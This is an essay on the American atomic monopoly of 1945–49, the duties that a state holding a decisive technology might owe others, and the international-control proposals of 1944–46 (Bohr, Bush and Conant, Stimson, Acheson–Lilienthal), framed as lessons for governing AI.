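# What a state with sole possession of a decisive technology owes others: the atomic control proposals of 1946 and their lessons for AI

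## The American atomic monopoly and the duties it might create

From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, a period historians call the atomic monopoly. In June 1946 the American government offered to give up its bombs and place the industry that produced them under an international authority, provided that other countries submitted to the same authority and that the change came in stages. The Soviet Union refused the terms. Talks at the United Nations continued into 1948, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

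States rarely offer to surrender a military advantage of that size. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI, partly because influential people inside the state with the monopoly had seriously considered giving it up. They cautioned that this is a single case, that one large shock could have changed the outcome, and that readers should pay more attention to how the people involved reasoned than to how it ended. Much of that reasoning concerned what a possessor (a state that alone holds a decisive technology, or clearly leads in it) owes everyone else.

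### What the United States held

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Lilienthal, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) gives a good contemporary inventory of the American monopoly. Five consultants wrote it after the State Department asked them in early 1946 for a plan of international control, which then meant putting atomic energy under binding international rules or an international body. The report lists the bombs, a stockpile of the material that explodes inside them, and supplies of raw material. It also lists the production plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, and the bomb plant and laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Finally, it includes a large group of skilled people and knowledge ranging from pure theory to know-how that can only be learned through practice.

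The United States shared some of this with Britain and Canada. Britain had started the first concerted bomb programme, paused it under the strain of the war, and moved its experts into the American Manhattan Project as a junior partner. The consultants judged that Britain and Canada had a share in the raw materials, the theory and some of the know-how, but for the most part not in the plants or the weapons.

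The plants mattered most, because the hard part of making a bomb was getting fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain its chain reaction. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which can't sustain that reaction. About 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which can, but the two behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so ordinary chemistry can't separate them. Engineers at Oak Ridge had to use their tiny difference in weight, repeating the separation many times in enormous factories. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so operators at Hanford made it by irradiating uranium in reactors, then extracted it by remote control because the fuel was so radioactive. A country that understood exactly how a bomb works could therefore still be years away from having one.

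Lilienthal and colleagues thought that sharing the theory in talks might shorten a rival's effort by a year or so, or might not shorten it significantly. They said they could not estimate this reliably without knowing the rival's plans. Either way, the rival would still need a major industrial programme lasting many years. President Harry Truman made a similar distinction when his cabinet discussed the bomb on 21 September 1945. According to the minutes in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945*, he had in mind an exchange of scientific knowledge and was not contemplating giving industrial knowledge away.

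Those in charge expected the monopoly to end but disagreed about when. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime science, guessed in September 1944 that the American and British lead would last three or four years, according to the history *The Manhattan Project*. The 1946 consultants reported a general view that the position would change profoundly within five to twenty years. The monopoly ended four years after the first American test.

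### The United Nations, the veto and the timeline

Diplomats drafted the Charter of the United Nations in San Francisco in the spring of 1945, when almost none of them knew that an atomic bomb was being developed. They gave responsibility for peace and security to a Security Council, which then had eleven members. Five were permanent: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. A decision needed seven votes, and on anything beyond procedure a single permanent member could veto it by voting against it. If an atomic treaty relied on the Council for enforcement, a permanent member that broke the treaty could therefore veto its own punishment. The veto protected the United States as well as the Soviet Union.

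In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a special commission on atomic energy, and the UN General Assembly created it the following month. The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) consisted of the Security Council's members plus Canada. It could only make recommendations to the Security Council, and a treaty would then need ratification by each government. Washington and Moscow could therefore each block a plan in the Council or by refusing to ratify the treaty.

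| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1945 | The United States tests the first atomic bomb |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | American aircraft bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 24 October 1945 | The UN Charter comes into force |
| 15 November 1945 | The United States, Britain and Canada issue the Agreed Declaration, committing themselves to seek international control |
| January 1946 | The General Assembly creates the UNAEC |
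| March 1946 | The State Department's consultants complete the Acheson–Lilienthal Report |
| June 1946 | Bernard Baruch presents the American plan to the UNAEC; the Soviet Union answers with its own |
| 31 December 1946 | The UNAEC votes on the American plan; the Soviet Union abstains |
| 1948 | The last, largely token debates on the plan take place |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb |

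### Five candidate duties

No treaty in 1945 set out what a country should do with an atomic monopoly. Arguments about its obligations had to start from more general ideas about danger, promises, dependence and power, which do not all lead to the same conclusions. Five duties are worth separating: restraint in using the weapon, keeping faith with partners, disclosure, sharing the benefits, and submitting the power to joint control.

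Of these duties, restraint is the easiest to justify. Someone who exposes other people to a danger they did not choose has a duty to take care that it does not harm them. In the Agreed Declaration of November 1945, the American, British and Canadian leaders acknowledged the facts behind this duty. In Lilienthal and colleagues' summary, they recognised that atomic weapons had brought destruction on a new scale and that no adequate military defence existed. Other countries could not protect themselves, so their safety depended on American conduct.

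Truman had an answer to the charge that America had created the danger. In his *Radio Report to the American People on the Potsdam Conference*, broadcast on 9 August 1945, Truman (1945) said that the enemy had been searching for the same weapon and that disaster would have followed if they had found it first. This is a serious defence of building the bomb, but it does much less to settle what the United States owed others once Germany had lost and no rival had one, since the danger to them then came from the country that held the weapon. On a wide reading, restraint also covers threats, because people under threat bear a risk even if no attack follows.

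The duty to keep faith with partners comes from a promise. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, as reproduced by the State Department's Office of the Historian, Britain and the United States promised not to use the weapon "against third parties without each other's consent". They also agreed not to pass information to third parties except by mutual consent. Britain had earned these promises with its own research, which the two countries had been pooling since 1940, as Truman acknowledged in his statement on Hiroshima, carried by the speech archive Speakola. Such a duty protects only the countries inside the agreement and can even work against those outside. An American president who decided that he owed the Soviet Union an account of the bomb would have needed Britain's consent to give one.

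The case for such an account, and for disclosure in general, draws on the idea that dependence creates duties. The philosopher Robert Goodin gave this idea its best-known form in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985). He argued that people are wrong to put obligations to family, friends and colleagues first and leave strangers what remains. In his view, duties arise wherever others are vulnerable to one's choices, whether or not one has promised them anything. A blog post on *The Vulnerability Principle* describes these duties as a matter of degree, with agents having special responsibilities to protect others to the extent that those others depend on their choices and actions. Few people have depended on anyone's choices more completely than the inhabitants of a large city depended on those of an atomic power in 1946. Even if they could not defend themselves, they had a claim to know what they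 faced.

A practical argument for disclosure also persuaded people who had little interest in moral philosophy. Governments cannot negotiate over a technology that only one of them understands. Lilienthal and colleagues held that the other members of the UNAEC needed to know enough to recognise that nobody had withheld anything important, and that this would take largely qualitative and theoretical information and almost no know-how. The wartime advisers who wanted to tell Moscow about the bomb before using it were asking for less than that. The next step is harder, because a controlling body that runs plants or searches for secret ones must know as much as the people it oversees. Disclosure on that scale is a large sacrifice, and no government would make it merely to keep a rival informed.

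A duty to share the benefits of atomic energy rests most naturally on capability. In 1945 people hoped that atomic energy would supply electric power and that radioactive tracers would serve medicine and research, and the United States was far ahead in both. In *Special Responsibilities*, Bukovansky, Clark, Eckersley and colleagues (2012) give a general account of what such a country owes and study why states accept, and others grant them, a distinctive role in handling global problems. They would assign these responsibilities to whoever can do most for the people who are most vulnerable to a global risk and who depend on those with the means to act. In their account, other states must also accept the role, and that acceptance can lapse.

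They argue, for example, that the United States must help address climate change because its emissions did much to cause the problem, it has the economic and technical capacity, and it can act without impoverishing its own people. A similar duty in 1946 would need the same three conditions. The United States undoubtedly had the capacity. Its causal responsibility was mixed, since it built the weapon, but the science behind it was international and other governments were also pursuing it. Whether it could help without too great a sacrifice depended on the kind of help. Sending tracers to foreign hospitals would have required almost no sacrifice from Americans, while sending reactors, which also make plutonium, might have required a large one.

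Joint control is the most demanding of the five, and Truman's language about the bomb seems at first to support it. In August 1945 he said that Americans must make themselves "trustees of this new force", to prevent its misuse and turn it to the service of mankind. On 27 October, in Central Park before a crowd that police estimated at perhaps a million, he called possession of the bomb "a sacred trust". In the same passage, which Time printed, he said that American possession threatened no nation and that he hoped world cooperation would one day allow governments to outlaw atomic weapons for good. He then boarded a warship and reviewed 47 ships of the fleet while more than 1,200 naval aircraft flew overhead.

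Trusteeship, the idea that a possessor holds a power on behalf of others and must answer for its use, is a demanding standard if taken literally. A trustee in private law manages property for someone else, may not use it for private gain, and must account to the beneficiary or a court. Truman named mankind as the beneficiary but named no court to which the United States would account. As assurance, he offered America's love of peace and its record in two wars, and in the August broadcast he also said that the three partners would keep the secret until someone found a means of control. A sceptic in Moscow could fairly call this a monopoly with good intentions. Yet within three weeks of the Central Park speech, Truman had signed the Agreed Declaration. Its closing lines, which he read to reporters, promised to consolidate and extend the authority of the United Nations (Truman Library, 1945).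 If he meant that, the trust was temporary, and it is fair to judge it by how the United States proposed to end it.

The political philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, a standard that a powerful state's good intentions would not be enough to meet. Wood's *Republican International Relations* applies this definition to states. In Wood's account, one agent dominates another if it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices that the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the powerful agent to take the other's interests into account. Domination does not require actual interference. A slave with a kind master is still a slave, and on this view a country that lives under another's atomic monopoly is unfree even if the possessor never makes a threat.

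Goodin and Pettit differ here on what a possessor must offer. Goodin's principle is about protecting interests, so a benevolent possessor might satisfy it while keeping its bombs, provided it used them only to deter aggression and shared the medical benefits. The same possessor would fail Pettit's test because it could withdraw its benevolence at will. Passing would require an arrangement that bound it from outside. Restraint and generosity would therefore be enough if the United States owed the world only good behaviour, but releasing the world from dependence would require joint control.

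Pettit has held that only representative states can claim non-domination in their dealings with others. On that view, Stalin's government could not complain of the American monopoly, though Britain or France could. *The Domination of States* (2016) disputes this restriction. It is also hard to apply to a weapon that would kill Soviet citizens, who had not chosen their government and had as much to fear as anyone. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Pettit (2016) wants peoples to be free from domination by international agencies as well as by other states. An atomic authority that answered to nobody, or in which one bloc could reliably outvote the other, would only replace one form of domination with another.

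### The duty to one's own citizens

All of this treats the possessor rather like a person with a conscience. The diplomat George Kennan, who shaped America's early Cold War policy towards the Soviet Union, thought this a basic mistake. In *Morality and Foreign Policy*, Kennan (1985) wrote that government is "an agent, not a principal". Its first obligation is to the military security, political integrity and well-being of the national society it represents. In his view, these needs require no moral justification, and a government deserves no reproach for acting on them. He compared its position to that of a lawyer towards a client. The comparison is strong, because a lawyer who gives away a client's property for the good of the neighbourhood is not being generous with anything of their own.

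Members of Truman's cabinet made the same case more bluntly. At the September 1945 meeting Fred Vinson, the Treasury Secretary, asked whether the United States should give everything and receive nothing, and recalled how the country had scrapped much of its navy and then slept until Japan attacked. The Attorney General, Tom Clark, agreed and wanted to go on carrying a big stick, according to the minutes at the Truman Library. Vinson's fear was reasonable, since Americans had disarmed by agreement within living memory and many believed they had suffered for it at Pearl Harbor.

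Secretary of State James Byrnes added an argument about authority. When Oppenheimer told him in October 1945 that someone should already have approached Stalin about the bomb, Byrnes replied, according to the record the Office of the Historian publishes, that the American people had elected Truman and that the responsibility was Truman's and his own. Byrnes was irritated, but he had a point. American voters, unlike mankind as a whole, could remove a president who misjudged Soviet intentions, and they would bear the consequences of the misjudgement. Nobody had asked them whether they wished to run that risk for the sake of mankind.

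Two further considerations support keeping the monopoly. First, some concessions are permanent. Even if a government can halt the transfer of a plant, it cannot take back a secret it has shared. Second, outsiders had differing interests. In 1946 the United States was sending its soldiers home while large Soviet forces remained in Europe, and American officials regarded the bomb as the counterweight. A West European who feared the Red Army might have asked the United States to keep its weapon, so concern for outsiders does not always favour giving up the monopoly.

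A more sceptical view is that talk of special duties is beside the point. In his review of *Special Responsibilities*, by Bukovansky and colleagues, the political scientist Stephen Walt (2013) objected that few if any great powers behave as the book would have them behave, and that leaders are rewarded for advancing the security of their own citizens. This description is hard to dispute, but it does not show that great powers have no such duties, just as widespread tax evasion does not show that nobody owes tax. The objection still matters in practice, because an offer that no government could defend to its own voters will not survive long enough to help anyone. Walt concluded that cooperation is most likely when the strongest states see it as serving their own narrow interest.

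Kennan exempted governments from moral reproach for acting on their security needs only if they conceived of those needs reasonably, and he specified that they must grant other countries' security needs the same legitimacy they claimed for their own. This duty is weaker than Goodin's or Pettit's. It would not oblige the United States to hand anything over, but it would oblige American officials to treat Soviet alarm at the monopoly as a reasonable response to a real danger, and to judge their own proposals by how they would look to a country without the bomb.

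Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, distinguished special duties, which bind particular people to particular others, from general duties, which are the same towards everyone. He suggested that the special duty to compatriots is a way of dividing up the general one, because the world's people are better protected if each government is responsible for its own. This makes the duty to citizens depend on the division of labour working. When one government's care for its own people puts everybody else at risk, the reason for the arrangement no longer holds. Kennan would presumably have replied that a government does not get its mandate from mankind in the first place, and evidence about 1946 cannot settle that disagreement.

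The two sides were closer in practice than in principle, because the monopoly was going to end. Lilienthal and colleagues pointed out that the United States, with its open politics and its reluctance to strike first, might be at a disadvantage in a world where many countries had atomic weapons. Even a government that cared only about Americans therefore had good reason to seek international control while it still had something to trade. The two sides still disagreed about how much risk to accept. A government that owed outsiders nothing would offer only what made its own citizens safer than waiting would, while one that owed them something should accept a little more danger than that, and in 1945 there was no agreed way to decide how much more.

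### Five questions to put to any offer

Duties stated this broadly can be used to justify almost any proposal. The terms of an offer are easier to compare, and five questions cover most of the differences among the plans of the 1940s.

1. **What does the possessor give up, and when?** Bombs, plants, fissile material and knowledge are different concessions. A promise to surrender the bombs at the end of a process of unstated length is worth much less to others than a promise with a date.

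2. **What must others reveal, and when?** A closed country gives something up when it admits inspectors or allows a survey of its uranium, even if it has no bomb. The order in which states would reveal information, accept inspection and hand things over, which negotiators called the stages, determined who had to trust whom first.

3. **Who decides?** Someone has to rule that one stage is complete and the next may begin, and someone has to rule that a state has cheated. The answer might be the possessor, a majority, an international staff, or a Security Council in which five states have a veto. Pettit's test applies here more than anywhere else.

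4. **What do others gain?** Relief from the threat is one possible gain, and access to power and research is another. A state that expects to have its own bomb in a few years will measure both against what it could get by waiting.

5. **Where does each side stand if the arrangement breaks down?** If all the plants are still on the possessor's soil, a collapse leaves it as strong as before and leaves the others with their secrets exposed. The consultants of 1946 proposed to move gradually towards a strategic balance, spreading internationally owned plants and stockpiles among countries so that a breakdown would favour no one state. Until the plants had spread, a breakdown would favour the United States, and Lilienthal and colleagues offered that to American readers as a reassurance.

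## Proposals to inform the Soviet Union, 1944–1945

Several people connected with the bomb project wanted the United States and Britain to talk to the Soviet Union, then their ally against Germany, about the weapon they were building. This was a much smaller proposal than the later plans to spread atomic plants around the world. Between July 1944 and September 1945, a Danish physicist, two administrators of wartime science, a committee of Chicago scientists and the American Secretary of War each argued for a version of it. Roosevelt and Truman followed none of this advice, but much of the reasoning reappeared in the policy Truman announced in November 1945.

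### Bohr's approach to Churchill and Roosevelt

Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned of the atomic bomb project when he reached England. In a memorandum to Roosevelt dated 3 July 1944, he observed that the project, though immense, had proved far smaller than physicists might have expected, and that the work kept revealing easier ways to produce the explosive material. He concluded that any advantage would be temporary but that competition in such weapons would pose a permanent danger. He later published long passages of the memorandum in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr 1950).

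Bohr did not think customary measures could prevent this competition. Stopping a race that countries prepared for in secret would take openness about industry and military preparations, and no government would accept that without a guarantee of common security. Governments would also have to believe in each other's sincerity, which they could test only by discussing what each was prepared to concede. Bohr thought the side with the lead should open that discussion while the allies were still fighting together.

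Scientists who had known one another before the war might make the first contact without committing their governments. In a March 1945 supplement to his 1944 memorandum, Bohr suggested that governments need only ask what each partner would do if the known possibilities of atomic physics came true. This would not have revealed any production methods. Bohr also warned against delay, because once rivals had begun serious preparations, an offer might look like "an attempt at coercion in which no great nation can be expected to acquiesce". Zaidi and Dafoe note that the memorandum gave no specifics about verification, stages or the fate of existing weapons. The supplement went a little further and proposed a standing committee of experts and international control over every major technical enterprise, military or industrial.

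Bohr saw Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. In September the two leaders met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and rejected the suggestion that the world should be informed about the atomic project with a view to an international agreement. Their note of the meeting, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), named after the British code word for the project, also called for enquiries into Bohr's activities. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, Churchill opposed talks with Moscow because he feared what he called "the threat from the east" and wanted an Anglo-American monopoly to secure the peace after the war.

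Roosevelt's thinking is harder to reconstruct. Vannevar Bush wrote an account of a White House meeting on 22 September, *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944). The president was disturbed about security. He wanted to know whether his advisers trusted Bohr, and how Felix Frankfurter, the Supreme Court justice who had urged him to see Bohr, knew anything about the project. Bush then summarised what he believed Bohr's ideas to be, which were immediate disclosure, use of the bomb as a threat against Germany, and British and American control after the war. The last is close to the opposite of what Bohr had written. Bush's mistaken summary cannot explain Roosevelt's refusal, because Roosevelt had heard Bohr in person, but it suggests that nobody in the room could defend the actual proposal.

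### Bush and Conant on the length of the lead

Bush left that meeting worried about how Roosevelt's talk of complete interchange with Britain after the war would affect relations with Russia. His *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) records that three days later he told Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that the president seemed to have thought the matter only part way through. On 30 September, Bush and James Conant sent Stimson a fuller paper. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) cites the historians Martin Sherwin and James Hershberg for the view that this paper grew out of the two men's concern about Roosevelt's "cavalier" belief in a lasting Anglo-American monopoly.

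Bush and Conant's argument rested mainly on their estimate that others could catch up in three or four years. If they were right, secrecy would give the United States only a short period of superiority, while the Soviet Union worked out of sight. Hydrogen bombs of enormous power might follow, and the United States could not hope to monopolise the raw materials. Bush and Conant therefore recommended a free exchange of scientific information, but not of manufacturing or military details, under an international organisation with access to laboratories, factories and military sites everywhere. The proposal reached Stimson, but neither he nor Bush forwarded it to Roosevelt, who died the following April.

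Meanwhile Bush looked for a less secret subject to try out the idea on. Wellerstein (2012), in *Biological Warfare*, reproduces a letter of October 1944 in which Bush proposed a full interchange among the world's biologists, with regular conferences on epidemics and a central body collecting public health information. A country developing germ weapons on a large scale would then run a fair risk of discovery. Bush told Conant that he was "thinking of an entering wedge", meaning a way into the problem of the bomb.

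Wellerstein objects that a conference invitation verifies nothing, because a government can run a separate secret programme or employ scientists who are willing to deceive their foreign colleagues. The objection is strong against the biological scheme and against Bohr's hope that a sudden disappearance of physicists would reveal a weapons programme. It has less force against the September memorandum, which included inspection. But because the Soviet Union was a closed country, Stalin's government would have given up much more by letting foreign inspectors into its factories than the United States would have by publishing physics.

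### The Franck Report and the conversation at Potsdam

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, believed that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. On that estimate the monopoly was worth keeping, and in April 1945 he told Stimson that continued American leadership in atomic weapons would greatly increase the chances of preserving peace (Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*). James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, argued similarly in the Interim Committee, which Stimson set up in May to advise on the bomb's use and on postwar policy. He wanted to push ahead with production and use the monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable. The committee tentatively agreed that the United States should stay ahead while seeking political agreements.

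On 11 June seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, completed a dissent, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). According to *The Manhattan Project*, they argued that an arms race was certain if the United States used the bomb on Japan before demonstrating it in an uninhabited place, and that only international control could stop that race. Such a demonstration would have disclosed the bomb to everyone at once, including the Soviet Union. Vaynman (2005) quotes their closing plea that the government treat the use of the bomb as "a problem of long-range national policy rather than military expediency".

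In a passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2011), Franck and colleagues warned that if no agreement immediately followed the first demonstration, an unlimited race would get "a flying start". If the race was coming anyway, the United States had every reason to delay it and increase its lead. Their support for openness therefore depended on the prospect of an agreement. By the same reasoning, a state that alone has a decisive technology and expects others to refuse an agreement should say nothing for as long as it can.

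The Interim Committee's scientific advisers, Robert Oppenheimer, Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence and Enrico Fermi, wrote in the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* that they could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war, and they leaned towards the view that military use would improve international prospects. But Oppenheimer and other scientists persuaded the committee to recommend that Truman tell the Soviets about the bomb before using it, and perhaps propose later talks on making it "an aid to peace".

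Truman told Stalin only the minimum at the Potsdam conference on 24 July, when he walked over without his interpreter and mentioned that the United States had a new weapon of unusually destructive force. According to a record published by the Office of the Historian, British and American officials had discussed what Truman might say if Stalin pressed for more, which was that he was not prepared to take the matter further at present. Stalin did not press. He said he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would make good use of the weapon against Japan. Stalin already knew about the bomb from his spies, so the news itself was unlikely to change Soviet behaviour. An invitation to future talks might have done so, but Truman did not offer one.

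### Stimson's change of mind

Stimson had helped cause that reticence. In May he had written in his diary that the bomb could be the "master card" of American diplomacy. At Potsdam he advised Truman that no control body could work if it relied on a police state, and that the United States should consider how its monopoly might help to change the Soviet system. By September he had abandoned this approach and told Truman that demanding internal reform would cause so much resentment that it would make the goal less likely (Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*).

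Stimson now argued that whether the Soviet Union needed four years or twenty to get the bomb mattered much less than whether it would be a willing partner when it did. If Americans kept negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip", Soviet distrust would grow and Soviet scientists would work harder. He admitted that an early approach was a gamble on Soviet good faith and might bring Soviet bombs a little sooner, but he thought this the smaller risk.

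Stimson proposed that the United States consult Britain and then go directly to Moscow. The three countries would stop making and improving bombs, the United States would impound those it had, and none of the three would use one in war unless all agreed. They might also share the commercial benefits of atomic energy. France, China and the United Nations would be brought in later. Stimson considered the direct American approach the most important point in the programme, because he expected the Soviets to dismiss any proposal from a conference that included many small nations.

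"The only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him," Stimson wrote. This is weak support for an agreement about secret factories, and his memorandum contains no system of inspection. The offer was also less generous than it sounds, because Stimson did not propose to destroy the bombs or hand over the plants. The United States could have resumed production quickly, while the Soviet Union would have stopped before making its first weapon. Stalin might reasonably have seen the offer as a way to preserve the American monopoly.

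On 21 September, Truman's cabinet discussed Stimson's proposal to open talks, and Fred Vinson and Tom Clark objected. Patterson backed Stimson in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, pointing out that Stimson's recommendations did not include revealing how to make the bomb as a weapon. But the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Bomb Secret* relayed a New York Times story that Henry Wallace, the Commerce Secretary, had proposed giving Russia the secret, and that the Army and Navy opposed telling anybody until someone discovered an antidote. The proposal to open talks must have been much harder to defend once newspapers had described it as giving away the secret.

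Truman chose a slower route, telling Congress on 3 October that he would seek international control, beginning with talks with Britain and Canada. Five days later he said that the United States did not intend to share its production methods. TASS, the Soviet news agency, relayed a Washington newspaper's prediction that the Russians would take this as pressure and work on a bomb "with redoubled energy".

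### From openness to stages

In November Bush gave Byrnes, by then Secretary of State, a plan that addressed who should move first. It began with a UN agency to spread scientific information and give scientists free access to one another's basic research. A UN inspection system would follow, and as it grew, countries would gradually exchange information about raw materials and plants, ending with the most secret industrial know-how. Countries would promise to use this knowledge only for commercial purposes. Finally, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as the first proposal to emphasise a staged process ending with the United States giving up the weapon.

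Proceeding in stages limits what each side can lose if the other cheats. If the Soviet Union had shut out the inspectors, the United States would have given away some knowledge of physics but kept its bombs. The same sequence also meant that the Soviet Union would open its mines and factories to inspection while the United States was still armed.

Byrnes asked what the United States should do with its bombs in the meantime. In *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, Bush and Groves tentatively suggested that the government could go on producing explosive material but announce that it would store it as bars instead of assembling it into bombs. Inspectors could verify this once an inspection system was working. The United States would lose only the ability to attack without a period of preparation, a small concession that directly addressed the fear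 of surprise attack. Groves's signature is notable because he had the most faith in a long monopoly.

| | Bush and Conant, September 1944 | Stimson, September 1945 | Bush, November 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the United States gives up | Scientific information; it keeps manufacturing secrets | Bomb production; it impounds existing bombs | Science first, industrial know-how later, bombs last |
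| What others reveal | Laboratories, plants and military sites | No inspection proposed | Research, then raw materials and plants |
| Who decides | An international organisation | The three governments, unanimously | UN bodies for science and inspection |
| What others gain | Science and warning of secret programmes | A say over any use of the bomb, and possible commercial benefits | Science, industrial knowledge and eventually American disarmament |
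| If it breaks down | The United States keeps its weapons and its lead in production | The United States can resume first | The United States keeps its bombs until the last stage |

In the Agreed Declaration of 15 November, Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada offered to share basic science with all nations. They held back practical information because much of it was as useful for bombs as for power stations. They would share it only once there were "effective, reciprocal, and enforceable safeguards" (quoted in the U.S. Naval Institute's *America and World Affairs*). They asked for a UN commission to propose ways to exchange basic science, confine atomic energy to peaceful uses, eliminate atomic weapons, and protect states that complied from those that cheated. Bohr had wanted openness in order to make control possible, but the declaration made most of it conditional on accepting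 control.

A State Department committee led by Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky drafted the American proposal for the foreign ministers' conference in Moscow that December. The proposal kept Bush's stages but allowed work on one to begin before the previous one was complete. Under a strict sequence, a dispute over whether inspectors had seen every uranium mine could have stopped all further American concessions. Overlapping stages would let the exchange of information continue during inspections, but the United States would risk giving up more before it knew whether inspection was effective.

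Byrnes found the Soviets surprisingly cooperative in Moscow. They had put atomic energy last on a long agenda, and they accepted the idea of a commission with one change. The Americans had planned to make it responsible to the General Assembly, according to a telegram of 19 December from the British minister Lord Addison to the Commonwealth governments (Addison (1945), in *Addison to Commonwealth Government*). The Soviets insisted that it answer to the Security Council on matters affecting security. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, this mattered because most members of the Assembly were closer to Washington than to Moscow, while the Soviet Union had a veto in the Council. Soviet agreement is therefore weak evidence that the new approach had won any trust, since Stalin had committed himself to little more than discussions he could block. The General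 Assembly then approved the commission without a dissenting vote, according to Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*.

### How much secrecy protected

In August 1945, while officials were still arguing over what to tell Moscow, the American government released a report by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth on the science behind the bomb and how the project had developed. Officials hoped it would prevent wild speculation and ease pressure from scientists to release everything. Smyth also justified its release on the grounds that the people of a free country had to decide questions about the bomb and needed the facts to do so. Wu judges that the Smyth Report supplied the basic facts but not enough to help a rival build a weapon. The United States asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return for this information, and delegates at the UNAEC later used the report as a common starting point for their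 technical discussions.

Soviet spies obtained much more than Smyth published. David Holloway, writing in the bulletin of the Cold War International History Project (1994), describes Soviet intelligence files that became available to researchers in the 1990s. They include a detailed account of the plutonium bomb that the Americans tested in July 1945, based on information from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project who spied for the Soviet Union. Igor Kurchatov and Yulii Khariton, who led the Soviet work, based their first bomb on this account. Kurchatov's memoranda also show that wartime intelligence from Britain and the United States had influenced the direction of his programme, which an earlier biographer had attributed to his scientific intuition.

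Secrecy kept the full story of the project from Truman until April 1945, after he had become president, but it did not stop Soviet spies from discovering the project. According to *The Manhattan Project*, Bohr was aware that the Russians had known about it since 1942.

The espionage record partly supports the objection that disclosure speeds up a rival. Kurchatov used the design information that spies obtained, so it evidently had value. But Bohr, Bush, Conant and Stimson proposed to acknowledge the project, share basic science, or open negotiations, not to hand over designs at the outset. The 1946 consultants thought that sharing the theory might save a rival a year or so, and a rival with good spies would presumably save less. American officials did not know how much Stalin had learned, so they can't be blamed for overestimating what silence protected. Their silence still did harm, because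 Stalin could see that his allies were hiding the bomb from him.

It is less clear that a state should offer to give up a temporary lead early. Suppose the Soviet Union needed four years to build a bomb. An immediate American offer to disarm would have spared it four years of exposure and deprived the United States of four years of superiority. Three years later, the same offer would have reduced both the Soviet exposure and the American superiority by only one year. Because the Soviet gain and the American loss shrink together, the approaching end of a monopoly does not by itself determine when the state holding it should act.

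Bohr and Stimson's case for an early offer to the Soviet Union also depended on two claims. The first was that delay would make the Soviet government less willing to agree, as it spent money on its own bomb and grew more suspicious. The second was that a permanent arms race would be so much worse than losing a few years' advantage that even a modest improvement in the chance of preventing it justified the loss. The second claim is stronger, but it supports an early offer only if the offer would improve that chance. Groves, who thought the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, could reasonably disagree, and the Franck Report argued that without an agreement it was better to delay revealing the bomb.

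Those who wanted to keep the bomb as leverage had trouble showing that it helped. Byrnes had expected the monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable. Zaidi and Dafoe, following the historian Gregg Herken, report that he accepted a cooperative approach in late 1945 after realising that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations. A defender of the monopoly could say that Byrnes gave up too soon, after only a few months. But the destruction of Hiroshima had already led Stalin to speed up his own programme, and by the time Byrnes arrived in Moscow with an offer, the competing preparations that Bohr had warned about were well under way.

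## The Acheson–Lilienthal Report: international ownership of dangerous activities

At the start of 1946 the United States had promised to negotiate over atomic energy but had no plan for the talks. On 7 January Secretary of State Byrnes asked a committee of five to study the controls and safeguards "necessary to protect this Government" during the negotiations. His deputy, Dean Acheson, chaired the committee. The other members were Vannevar Bush, James Conant, General Groves and John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War. They decided at their first meeting that they could not judge safeguards without a plan, and that other governments would expect the American delegate to bring one.

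The committee asked five consultants to draft the report, and they began on 23 January. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity. Robert Oppenheimer had directed Los Alamos. Chester Barnard was president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, Charles Thomas was a vice-president of the chemical firm Monsanto, and Harry Winne was a vice-president of General Electric. They toured Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, worked on almost nothing else for seven weeks, and signed their report on 16 March. The State Department published it on 28 March as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), though it is better known by the names of the two chairmen. Byrnes wrote in a foreword that he was releasing it as a basis for discussion, not as policy. The United States made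 its formal offer in June.

The consultants said that they had started far apart, expected only to list alternatives, and come to agree by studying the facts. Oppenheimer knew the physics much better than the other consultants. OSTI, the Energy Department's information office, records that the board followed his lead, and Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, describes him as the report's primary author. His role perhaps makes their unanimity a little less impressive, although Thomas and Winne had also worked on the bomb project.

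### Why a ban or inspection would not be enough

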